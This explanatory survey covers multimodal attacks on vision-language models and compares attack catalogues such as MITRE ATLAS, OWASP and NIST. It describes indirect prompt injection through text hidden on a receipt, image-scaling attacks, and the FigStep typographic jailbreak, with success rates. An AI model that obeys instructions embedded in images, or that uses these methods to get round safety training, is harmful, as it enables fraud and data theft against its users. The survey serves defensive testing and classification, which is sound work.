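# Catalogues of multimodal attacks on vision-language models: attack types, definitions and coverage

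## How models read images and sound, and what counts as an attack

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. "Multimodal model" is a wider term that also covers language models that take audio or video. Each extra kind of input gives an attacker another way to attack the model, and research on such attacks has grown fast. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google Scholar search on attacks against vision-language models returned about 2,670 papers for 2024 alone, a crude count that gives a sense of the scale. Several organisations therefore maintain lists of attack types, called catalogues. Each entry has a name, a definition and often an identifier, and testers use the entries to decide what to try on a model.

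The definitions in these catalogues assume some knowledge of how a model gets from a picture to an answer. For example, an employee might photograph a restaurant receipt and upload it to her company's expense assistant, which runs on a vision-language model, with a short message asking it to file the claim. The assistant should find the merchant, the date and the total, and enter them.

### From the photo to the answer

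The application first combines the photo and the employee's sentence into one message, usually with standing instructions from the company. Anthropic's *Vision*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, lists three ways to attach the picture: as data inside the request, as a reference to a file uploaded earlier, or as a web address. If the application uses a web address, whoever runs that site chooses which picture the model receives.

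The service then often shrinks the photo, because a larger image takes more computation to process. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, an image sent to Claude keeps its proportions and shrinks until neither side exceeds a maximum length and the number of 28-by-28-pixel squares is within a limit. An A4 page scanned at 1,075 × 1,520 pixels would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 squares, and the standard limit is 1,568, so the service reduces the page to 924 × 1,307 pixels. The reduction can be much larger. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6,000 × 6,000 image on GPT-5.6 comes to 35,344 squares at original detail and 2,500 at the next setting down. Some models resize every image to one fixed size. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), Alibaba's first Qwen-VL model used 448 × 448, while later versions let the size vary.

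The image then goes to the vision encoder, a neural network that divides it into small squares (patches) and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each. Developers often train the encoder beforehand to match images with their captions. In Google's Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image of 896 × 896 pixels yields a grid of 64 × 64 patches, 4,096 in all, and averaging neighbouring vectors reduces these to 256 "visual tokens", each covering 56 × 56 pixels. For an image of the same size, *VTCBench* (2025) reports 1,024 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL.

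These vectors are not yet in a form that the language model can use, since it has its own vector space, the one in which it represents words. A small network, the projection, maps the image vectors into that space. In Qwen3-VL, as the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes, the projection has two layers and compresses each 2 × 2 block of image vectors into one visual token. The team first trained only this part, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar data, and left the encoder and the language model untouched; only afterwards did it train all three together. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, write the usual objective of this first stage as

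$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\log P_\Theta\left(X_a \mid f_W(H_v)\right)$$

where $H_v$ is the encoder's output for the image, $f_W$ the projection, $X_a$ the correct caption and $P_\Theta$ the language model. Training adjusts $W$ until the language model finds the right caption likely. The formula rewards correct description and has no term for refusing anything, which will matter below.

*A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the projected image vectors take their place in the language model's context just as word vectors do. The model then generates its answer token by token, using both the image and the text. The printed total, the small type at the foot of the receipt and the employee's own sentence therefore all end up in one sequence. Markers can show where the image starts and ends, but no vector reliably records who wrote the words on the receipt or whether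 that person had the authority to instruct the assistant.

### Systems that convert to text first

In many earlier systems, a character-recognition program turned the receipt into plain text, or a speech-recognition program turned sound into a transcript, and a text-only language model worked from the result. The language model in such a system never receives pixels or sound waves, so tampering with them matters only if it changes the recognised words. The company can also run an ordinary text filter over all the text the model receives.

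A model that takes image vectors directly offers no such checkpoint. *Securing Agentic AI*, from NVIDIA's red team (a group that attacks systems to test them), shows that a row of pictures can spell out a command as a rebus, with no written words for character recognition to find. The team concludes that filters based on character recognition are becoming ineffective. That is true for content that contains no writing, but it seems too strong for plain writing, which a filter running alongside the model can still catch.

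### Where an attacker can step in

| Stage | What happens to the receipt | What an attacker could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training, long before | The developer trains the model on images and text | Plant examples that teach the model to react to a hidden trigger |
| The physical scene | The employee photographs the paper | Print words or a pattern on the receipt, or leave them next to it |
| Upload | The file enters the message | Alter the file, or replace the picture behind a web address |
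| Resizing | The service reduces the number of pixels | Prepare a picture whose visible content changes when it shrinks |
| Encoder and projection | Patches become vectors | Compute small pixel changes that push the vectors elsewhere |
| Joint processing | The language model combines picture and text | Supply instructions for it to follow, or two harmless parts that combine into a harmful request |

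Resizing is the easiest stage to overlook because it seems routine. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that a user can upload one picture while the model receives, in effect, another. On Google's Gemini command-line tool, an image that looked harmless at full size led the system to send the user's calendar data to an attacker. The attack also relied on the set-up approving every action by connected tools without asking the user. The abstract of a Black Hat Europe talk on the same attack, also titled *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), names audio transformations as another preprocessing step open to this kind of manipulation.

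### Jailbreaks, injections, mechanisms and hazards

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model break its safety rules. Suppose the employee types a request for advice on forging receipts, and the model refuses. If she then puts the request in a picture, hoping the model will answer, she is attempting a jailbreak and is both the user and the attacker.

Prompt injection is an input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the instruction into the conversation, for example to override the company's spending rules. It is indirect when the instruction is in content that the model was asked to process. A restaurant owner who prints a line on his receipts telling any software to record a higher total is attempting indirect injection, and the employee who submits the receipt is a victim who may never notice. Catalogues vary in how they word these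 definitions, and an attack can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) handle this overlap by classifying each attack by its primary objective. Jailbreaks target the model's harmlessness, while injections target its choice of whose instructions to follow.

An attack's mechanism is the way it makes the model misbehave, and its hazard is the kind of harm that the output could cause. Reports of attacks often confuse the two. Readable text on the receipt is a mechanism, and it could lead to different hazards, such as a fraudulent payment or a leak of colleagues' bank details. A computed pattern of pixel changes with no readable text could also cause the fraudulent payment.

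### What the attacker knows and controls

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers set during training), and can calculate how to change an image to move the output in a chosen direction. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows part of the system. This is common with vision-language models because developers reuse public vision encoders in otherwise closed products. Dai and colleagues note that most attacks on large vision-language models go through the encoder or the projection. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the interface. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) adopts a strict version in which the attacker submits images with text and gets back only text, without probabilities. The attacker starts without knowing how the service resizes images, though queries alone can reveal some of this, such as whether it crops them.

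A black-box attacker can adjust his input after each answer, or he can build the attack on a different model he has and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. The restaurant owner prints his receipts and never sees the expense assistant's replies, so he has to rely on transfer unless he can get hold of the same assistant.

Of 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box, and 9 a mix of these. Fifty-eight of the studies involved images or video, and only 9 involved audio.

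An attacker's control is separate from their knowledge of the model. The employee controls her own input, including every pixel of the file. The restaurant owner controls third-party content. Someone who leaves a printed card on the table controls only that piece of the physical scene, even if he knows every weight in the model, and he can't choose the angle or lighting at which the employee's phone captures it. Someone who gets pictures into a developer's training data controls none of these inputs but can affect every later user.

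### Attack success rate

Experiments mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{J(y_i) = \text{success}\}$$

Here $y_i$ is the model's response to attempt $i$, $J$ is the judge (a person, a list of keywords or, most often now, another language model), and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The main choices are which attempts to include and what to use as $J$.

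If the test prompts include requests the model would have answered without the attack, those still count as successes. This is one reason some tests instead report the resilience gap, the drop from the model's ordinary safety score. The choice of judge can change the success rate just as much. For part of their study, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched responses for 17 stock refusal phrases, then had GPT-4o recheck every response without one, because a keyword list alone would have counted refusals in other words as compliance.

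Definitions of success vary even more. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) asks the target model to describe an image at two sizes, and counts an attack as successful if the description reveals the hidden text at 64 × 64 pixels but not at 512 × 512. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the description with the hidden text without access to the image. Under this rule, an attack on an expense assistant succeeds even if the assistant transcribes a hidden line and then ignores it, whereas the same attack would fail under a rule that counts altered expense claims.

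An attack's chance of success also depends on the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, at least one of $k$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. An attack that works 10% of the time therefore has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Real tries are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each answer can do better than the formula predicts. *Chameleon* (2025) reports 84.5% success against Gemini 2.5 Flash for an attack that uses the model's feedback to refine the image, against an average of 32.1% for fixed attacks. That comparison does not separate the benefit of making more tries from the benefit of choosing each try better.

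### Why safety training on text may not carry over

Developers train language models extensively to refuse harmful requests, and much of that training uses text. Li and colleagues tested how far these refusals extend to images. They presented 472 harmful requests to ten vision-language models in different combinations of image and text, about 11,300 samples per model, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each response was a refusal. In the most informative condition, the text was a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity shown in the image. Only the image contained the harmful content, either as a picture of the activity or as written words.

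| Model | Harmful request as text, no image | Harmful words in the image, neutral question | Harmful picture, neutral question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |

The percentages are refusal rates for four of the ten models. Words inside an image mostly still trigger a refusal, presumably because the model recognises them as words. Pictures trigger refusals much less reliably, and the size of the drop varies greatly between models. A harmful intention is less clear in a picture of an activity than in a sentence, so some of these answers may not be safety failures. All ten models have open weights and at most 32 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

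Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion, though. Li and colleagues found an average of 88 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total, whose suppression cut refusals of harmful text by 9 to 33 percentage points. When they ran the same search with harmful images, they found between zero and nine neurons, and suppressing those had no systematic effect.

The cause is less settled. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the distance that remains between image vectors and word vectors after the projection is trained to caption. Across only a handful of older models, such as LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, a larger distance correlated with more unsafe answers (0.71). Adding a term to the training objective to shrink this distance lowered the unsafe rate by up to 16.3%. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) gives a compatible explanation, in which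 adding an image shifts the model's internal activations towards those of safe inputs.

The newer results fit this explanation only in part. Yang and colleagues start from the observation that even a blank image can weaken refusals. In the 2026 data, however, a blank image lowered the refusal rate for harmful text by more than two percentage points in only two of the ten models. Li and colleagues found the same contrast between text and images in models released as multimodal from the start, so attaching a vision encoder to a finished language model cannot be the whole cause.

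Better refusals would do little to stop the restaurant owner. The content of an instruction to record a higher total gives a model no reason to refuse it. The instruction is harmful only because of who wrote it, and refusal training does not teach a model to check who the author is.

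## The catalogues and what their entries say

To report whether the expense assistant obeys the restaurant owner's printed line, a tester needs a name for the attack that others will recognise. At least seven catalogues offer one, not counting academic classifications and the taxonomy of the industry consortium MLCommons. The names vary in breadth, from "prompt injection", which covers nearly any instruction an attacker could slip to a model, to "malicious image patches", which covers one way of preparing a picture.

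### An ATLAS entry, field by field

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, ATLAS began in 2020 as a joint effort with Microsoft and copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Each column of the ATLAS matrix is a tactic, a goal the attacker has at some stage, such as stealing data. The techniques listed under each tactic are methods for reaching that goal.

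Prompt injection is one of these techniques. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* defines it, and two unofficial copies of the ATLAS data, PromptRiskDB and insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*, show most of the entry's other fields.

| Field | Content for prompt injection | Use to a tester |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | AML.T0051 | Refers to the attack even if its name changes |
| Name | LLM Prompt Injection | Helps people find the entry |
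| Definition | Malicious prompts that make a language model act in unintended ways | Decides whether an attack belongs here |
| Parent and sub-entries | No parent; three forms: direct, indirect and triggered | Narrows down how the prompt arrives |
| Tactic | Execution | Places the attack within a longer intrusion |
| Evidence | "Realized": observed in real attacks | Helps decide what to test first |
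| Examples | Case studies | Show the technique used on an actual system |
| Mitigations | AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024), among others | Suggests what to check after a success |

In the identifiers, AML stands for adversarial machine learning, T for technique and M for mitigation. A sub-entry adds three digits, so the indirect form of prompt injection is AML.T0051.001.

Case studies link catalogue entries to specific attacks. In one that CyberDefenders retells, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that approved requests for cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, searched for inputs that the copy misclassified, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have denied. An ATLAS case study lists the techniques of such an attack in order, so a defender can consider at which step someone would have noticed it.

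MITRE's three forms of prompt injection differ in how the attacker's prompt reaches the model. In *Direct* injection, the attacker prompts the model himself, either to gain a foothold in the system or to misuse the model, for example to produce harmful content. In *Indirect* injection, the prompt arrives through a separate channel, such as "text or multimedia pulled from databases or websites", and may be invisible to the user. In *Triggered* injection, a user's action or another event in the victim's environment sets off the prompt. Triggered prompts often target AI agents, and the attacker may have planted them well in advance.

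Under these definitions, the same photo of a receipt can fall into three categories. If the restaurant owner printed the extra line, the attack is indirect. The receipt didn't come from a database or website, but the words "such as" in the definition leave room for an uploaded photo. If the employee added the line herself to inflate her claim, the attack is direct, because she is a user injecting a prompt. If the photo sits in a shared folder until the assistant processes the month's claims, the triggered form probably fits best.

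These entries cover images and sound under the word "multimedia". MITRE named all three forms for how the instruction arrives, not for the medium that carries it. A team can therefore truthfully report that it tried AML.T0051.001 after testing the assistant only with text on web pages.

It is also unclear what counts as a "prompt". A tester might file a computed pattern of pixel changes under prompt injection because of its effect, or under another ATLAS technique, Evade AI Model, because of how the attacker built it.

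### How ATLAS grows and what counts as evidence

MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques in release 2026.05, last modified on 27 May 2026. A summary of this release lists 25 of the techniques, from Active Scanning to Poison Training Data, and none of those 25 is specific to images or audio. CyberDefenders counts about 170 techniques, including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies.

MITRE ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, in autumn 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.1.0, in November. Techniques and sub-techniques together rose by about half between autumn and May. Much of the growth concerned AI agents, so it is little evidence that ATLAS now covers pictures and sound in more detail. Because the contents change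 between releases, a claim to have covered ATLAS means little without a version number.

Outside organisations supply a good part of the new material in ATLAS, which MITRE publishes for free. MITRE (2026) credits Secure AI, a project it runs with member organisations, with helping to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The members it thanks include banks, Microsoft and several security firms, such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet. Some of these companies sell protection against the attacks that ATLAS lists. The project also set up a way for anyone to propose techniques, mitigations and case studies.

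Published research or a documented incident backs every technique in MITRE's catalogue, according to CyberDefenders. Since version 5.0.0, MITRE has also rated how strong the evidence is. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if attackers have used it in a real incident.

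MITRE rates prompt injection as a whole "realized", while PromptRiskDB's *Indirect* lists the indirect form as only "demonstrated". The difference could reflect the evidence or just the age of PromptRiskDB's copy. More importantly for vision-language models, MITRE rates each entry as a whole, not each medium within it. One incident with a text prompt is enough to make prompt injection "realized", so the label doesn't show that anyone has used a picture this way outside a demonstration.

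### OWASP's ranking of risks

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its top-ten lists of software risks. Its list for language-model applications is much shorter than ATLAS because it ranks risks for developers rather than recording every method. Prompt injection is first, with the identifier LLM01.

Under OWASP's 2025 definition, prompt injection occurs when an input changes the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. People need not be able to see or read the input, as long as the model processes it. The definition would therefore cover pale type that the employee overlooks and text that appears only after the service shrinks the photo. In a short passage on multimodal models, OWASP also warns that attackers could exploit interactions between kinds of input, for instance by hiding instructions in an image that accompanies harmless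 text. Scenario 7 in the entry's list of examples describes the same attack, in which the model processes the image and text together and the hidden prompt changes what it does.

A new edition followed on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Respan, a software vendor, reports that the new entry added cross-modal attacks, with instructions inside an image or an audio file. Invicti, another vendor, names images, audio and video, and calls this route increasingly viable and mostly undefended. Respan's "added" seems too strong, because the 2025 text already had the hidden image and warned of cross-modal attacks. The new part is the explicit mention of audio and, in Invicti's account, video.

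Both vendors also use "cross-modal" more loosely than researchers often do. In the narrower sense, the meaning of a cross-modal attack arises only when the model combines two inputs, whereas an instruction spoken in a recording is complete in itself. OWASP's scenario 7 is closer to the spoken instruction, because the text beside the image is harmless and nothing in the scenario requires it to complete the instruction.

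To produce the ranking, the project team collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and weighted practitioners' votes at about 75% and the incident data at about 25%, according to Cyber Security News. Respan reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. The project leads attribute this to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard against prompt injection that few clean cases reach public databases.

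That could be right, but other explanations fit the low counts just as well. Successful injections may go unnoticed, for example when an employee never checks the total the assistant recorded. Public vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in particular products, so an attack that uses a doctored receipt may not appear in them. Attackers may also simply use prompt injection less than practitioners fear. The incident data don't show which explanation is correct, so first place in the list mainly reflects what practitioners worry about, not how often images or sound carry the attack.

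### NIST and Cisco

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy, a classification with defined terms, as AI 100-2. The current final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). NIST sells no security products, though some authors work at a university or in industry.

According to the OECD's summary, the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by whether the attacker wants to undermine a system's availability, integrity or privacy, by what he can do and has access to, and by how much he knows about the way the model learned. For generative AI, it covers supply-chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse violations and the security of AI agents. It does not classify attacks by type of input, so an instruction on a receipt and the same instruction in an email would fall in the same class if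 the attacker's aim, access and knowledge were the same.

This gives NIST's taxonomy an advantage over ATLAS for planning a test. A tester who works through NIST's questions has to state whether the restaurant owner can see the model's weights and whether he wants a false total or colleagues' bank details, and those answers determine which attacks are realistic. But the questions do not prompt her to try a photo as well as an email. NIST's evidence comes from a literature review, consultation with experts and the authors' own research, so the taxonomy can include attacks that have only been shown in a laboratory.

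NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft has a new number, SP 2400-102. It focuses on attacks against AI agents and adds a second index just for those attacks. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, so anyone searching across editions will need to use both terms.

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, published its own scheme in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (December 2025). The report argues that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists each cover only part of the problem. It opens by dividing the threats into four groups: harmful or deceptive content, tampering with models and data, manipulation of a running system (including prompt injection), and failures in the wider ecosystem, such as collusion between agents.

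The criticism is fair but limited. A top-ten list leaves things out by design, and ATLAS describes what attackers do without trying to list every harmful answer a model might give. Cisco also has a commercial reason to present the field as fragmented, because companies that feel they need a single framework may also want a single supplier. The groups in the broader scheme overlap, since harmful content is a hazard and prompt injection is a mechanism, so one attack can belong to both. The four groups also don't separate text, images and sound.

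### Finer lists

*Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*, a poster from CrowdStrike, another security vendor, lists more than 185 named techniques, all within prompt injection. ATLAS has only one technique and three forms for prompt injection, so the poster gives testers far more ideas. Its hierarchy separates direct from indirect paths and also sorts the ways attackers phrase their prompts.

The number is hard to interpret, however, because it depends on how finely techniques are split, and CrowdStrike's page for the poster gives no rule for what evidence a technique needs. The poster is also marketing, which CrowdStrike offers with the advice not to defend models "blindly". A vendor gains more from a long list than from a short one, though that does not make the techniques wrong.

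Chapter T9 of the Adversarial AI Threat Modeling Framework (AATMF), in SnailSploit's *Volume III*, covers attacks through media other than text. It contains 17 techniques, each with an identifier, a risk score, a rating and a number of procedures, which are concrete ways to carry it out. Image-Based Prompt Injection is T9-AT-001, Audio Instruction Embedding is T9-AT-002 and Video Manipulation Attacks is T9-AT-003. Other entries cover file formats, compression, document structure and systems that combine several sensors. As a checklist specific to images, sound and video, the chapter offers more than ATLAS or OWASP.

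The numbers in the chapter are less reliable than the names. Malicious Image Patches scores 248 and is rated "high", while a score of 250 in another chapter is rated "critical", and the overview gives no evidence to justify such fine distinctions. Fourteen of the 17 techniques have exactly ten procedures each, which looks more like a target than a count of known attacks. Two of the exceptions, Cross-Modal Confusion with four procedures and Multimodal Chaining with one, are the entries that most depend on having several kinds of input. The overview also has no definitions, so readers have to guess how Image-Based Prompt Injection differs from OCR (optical character recognition) Bypass Techniques.

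Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language models, keeps a database in which each entry is instead a finding from a research paper. It is unusually open about the evidence for the entry in its *Multimodal Prompt Injection* (LMVD-b22b99cb), which rests on one preprint, a paper posted before peer review. Promptfoo marks the entry as "paper-reported", documents no independent reproduction, assigns no severity and notes that the identifier isn't official.

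The entry shows why such labels are useful. It lists four models as evaluated in the paper but eight as affected. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B are on both lists, though neither accepts images, so any attack on them must have used text. Both of the entry's example attacks are also text prompts. "Multimodal" describes the paper as a whole, and the entry combines instructions typed by the user, those in web pages and PDF files, and those in pictures. A database with one entry per paper can therefore be coarser than ATLAS, which at least separates the direct from the indirect form.

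### The catalogues side by side

| Catalogue | Unit listed | Images, audio and video | Evidence for an entry | Latest version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack technique | "Multimedia" in the indirect form of prompt injection | Published research or a documented incident, with three levels of maturity | 2026.05, May 2026 |
| OWASP Top 10 | Risk to an application | Images in 2025; also audio and, in one account, video in 2026 | About 75% practitioners' votes, 25% incident data | August 2026 |
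| NIST AI 100-2 | Class of attack, by aim, access and knowledge | Not a criterion for sorting | Literature review, experts and the authors' research | 2025; draft successor November 2026 |
| Cisco framework | Threat, including harmful content | Not a criterion in its four broad groups | Cisco's own analysis | December 2025 |
| CrowdStrike poster | Named injection technique | Top level sorts by path and prompting method | No stated rule | Undated |
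| AATMF, chapter T9 | Technique with a risk score | Whole chapter, 17 techniques | No stated rule; cites some research results | 2025–2026 update |
| Promptfoo database | Finding from a paper | One entry combines text, documents and images | A research paper, reproduced or not | Grows entry by entry |

The catalogue with the most detail on images and sound states no rule for evidence, while those with the clearest rules cover these media in the least detail. To work around this, a tester can take ideas from AATMF or CrowdStrike and report the results under ATLAS identifiers, but she has to record the medium separately because the identifiers don't include it.

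### Filing one receipt

Suppose the restaurant owner prints his instruction in pale grey under the total, the employee photographs the receipt without noticing it, and the assistant records the higher amount. For comparison, suppose the employee also attempts a jailbreak by writing her refused request for advice on forging receipts on a piece of paper and photographing it. The closest match in the catalogues for each photo is as follows.

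| Catalogue | Owner's hidden instruction | Employee's forbidden request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001 | Direct prompt injection, AML.T0051.000, or LLM Jailbreak, AML.T0054 |
| OWASP Top 10 | LLM01, as indirect injection | LLM01, as jailbreaking |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection, against integrity | Misuse violation |
| Cisco framework | Manipulation of a running system | The same, with harmful content as the result |
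| CrowdStrike poster | Indirect path | Direct path |
| AATMF | T9-AT-001, Image-Based Prompt Injection | T9-AT-001 again |
| Promptfoo database | LMVD-b22b99cb | LMVD-b22b99cb again |

The catalogues agree well on the owner's receipt. Every catalogue has a place for it, and ATLAS, OWASP, NIST and CrowdStrike all distinguish the user's instructions from instructions that come with outside content. Two testers classifying the photo independently would probably choose the same ATLAS entry.

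People classifying the same attack would agree less often in AATMF. The owner's line is an image-based injection, but a receipt is also a document, which suggests Document Structure Exploitation (T9-AT-012). If the text is faint enough to escape a character-recognition filter, OCR Bypass Techniques (T9-AT-005) also fits. If the owner replaces the line with a computed pattern, Visual Adversarial Examples (T9-AT-006), Embedding Vector Manipulation (T9-AT-013) and Malicious Image Patches (T9-AT-017) are all plausible. These names reflect a real change in how the attack works, which OWASP's LLM01 would not distinguish at all. But without definitions to separate the techniques, a count of how many a test has covered depends heavily on who classifies the attacks.

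Tables that map one catalogue onto another help readers find entries, but they don't make the entries equivalent. *Prompt Injection*, a page in a small catalogue named Gurple, matches its entry G-1.1 with a method (the ATLAS technique AML.T0051), a goal (the ATT&CK tactic Execution) and a type of software weakness (CWE-77). MITRE has since complicated such tables further by adding prompt injection to ATT&CK on 13 October 2026, according to the Japanese news report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). The attack on the expense assistant can therefore now appear in two MITRE catalogues.

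### Whether a jailbreak is a prompt injection

The example of the employee's photo shows a disagreement about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP treats it as a form in which the input makes the model disregard its safety rules. NIST's January 2024 edition similarly placed jailbreaks under direct prompt injection. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", called that a misclassification. The OECD summary of the 2025 edition lists misuse violations alongside prompt injection, which leaves room for jailbreaks that are not injections.

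MITRE's ATLAS only partly separates prompt injection from jailbreaks. It gives producing harmful content as an example of a purpose of direct prompt injection, which covers most jailbreaks, but it also lists jailbreaks as a separate technique. Promptfoo's entry doesn't distinguish the two. Its first example of multimodal prompt injection is a typed request for instructions on making a weapon, wrapped in a story. By the definitions used here, that is a jailbreak and involves no instructions from a second party.

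Gurple separates the two by what the attack bypasses. *Prompt Injection* uses the term only for attacks that bypass the security layers of the surrounding system, such as authentication or the checks on inputs and outputs. Under that rule, the employee's photo would be a prompt injection only if it also bypassed one of those layers. According to the page, the distinction is less clear when an attacker chains several techniques.

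There is a reasonable case for OWASP's broad usage. Both attacks give the model an input that overrides what the developer wanted, and the same text in the same picture can be used for either. The owner could print a line telling the assistant to drop its safety rules for the rest of the conversation, which would be both an injection and a jailbreak. Mentioning both attacks in one entry also helps developers who read only that entry.

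But under the broad usage, the attack success rate for "prompt injection" depends on the mix of attacks in the test. If a model gives in to 5% of jailbreaks and 75% of indirect injections, a test with 80 jailbreaks and 20 injections would give a rate of 19%, while a test with 20 jailbreaks and 80 injections would give 61%. Jain and colleagues classify each attack by its primary objective, which avoids the mixing but forces a choice in cases such as the owner's double-purpose line. It seems better to record, for each attempt, both whose instructions the model followed and whether it broke a safety rule.

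Readers can't tell from either fact what the attacker had to make. An attacker needs a printer to put pale type on paper, but may need access to a model's weights to compute a pattern. The next five sections therefore group attacks by what carries them: text in the image, computed changes to pixels, a request split between inputs, sound and video, and training data.

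## Instructions written as text in images

A typographic attack uses readable text inside an image. The restaurant owner's pale line about a higher total and the employee's photographed request for advice on forging receipts are both examples. The text may get past filters that would have stopped it in a typed message. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) uses images to make a system reveal the documents it draws on. According to the paper, the defences that companies deploy against prompt injection examine the typed input but ignore the accompanying pixels.

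### From misleading labels to FigStep

The first typographic attacks used a misleading label, rather than an instruction, to change what a model recognised. *Walking the Embedding Space* recounts that Goh and colleagues noted this effect early on in vision-language encoders. These encoders learn to match images with captions, and a word written in an image is often a good clue to its caption. A note reading "invoice" next to a receipt could therefore move the image's vectors towards those of invoices.

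*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how later work extended the idea. One group had models write the misleading text. Another group's attack, SceneTAP, fitted the text to its surroundings and still misled models after the text was printed and rephotographed. A third group found that even irrelevant symbols can cause errors, because models learn accidental associations from images on the web. This last attack fits the definition above only if the symbols are readable text.

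*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes a jailbreak that relies on models' ability to read text in images. The attack rewords a forbidden question as the heading of an unfinished list, renders the heading as an image of black text on a white background, and adds a harmless typed message asking the model to complete the list.

In FigStep, the typed message directs the model to the picture, so the two inputs work together. This is the main difference from prompt injection, where the restaurant owner's line works only if the model follows it instead of the employee's request to file the claim. Training the company's assistant to rank typed messages above any text in a photo might stop the owner's attack, but it would not stop the employee's jailbreak.

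Gong and colleagues tested six open models on 500 harmful questions covering ten topics. They counted an attack as successful if any of five tries produced a forbidden answer, and people judged the roughly 66,000 responses by hand. The attack's average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% when the same questions were typed, though rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Question typed | FigStep |
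| --- | --- | --- |
| CogVLM | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| MiniGPT-4, built on Llama 2 7B | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4, built on Vicuna 13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |

CogVLM shows the largest gain, but this is weak evidence because the model handled questions without an image badly. It often replied that the image contained no such information, so its low rate for typed questions reflects a failure to process them more than refusal. The version of MiniGPT-4 built on Vicuna answered most typed questions anyway. The clearest evidence comes from the version built on Llama 2, whose developers had trained it carefully to refuse. On seven of the ten topics, it answered about 5% of typed questions and 77% of those shown as images.

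Counting an attack as successful if any of five tries works raises these rates. On a subset of 50 questions, a single try succeeded 82% of the time against LLaVA and about 60% of the time against the other two models tested. At a 60% success rate, five independent tries would succeed at least once 99% of the time. The actual rates for those two models were 90% and 82%, so some questions resist repeated attempts.

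### Why the same words can succeed as pixels

FigStep changes both the medium and the wording. Gong and colleagues gave three models the same 50 questions in several forms to separate their effects.

| What the model received | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Plain question in the image, typed request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
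| List heading in the image, nothing typed | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| List heading and request to complete it, both typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| List heading in the image, request typed (FigStep) | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The last two rows contain the same words, so the difference between them comes from whether the words were typed or shown in an image. Using an image is not enough on its own, since the second row shows that a picture of the plain question worked worse on LLaVA than typing it.

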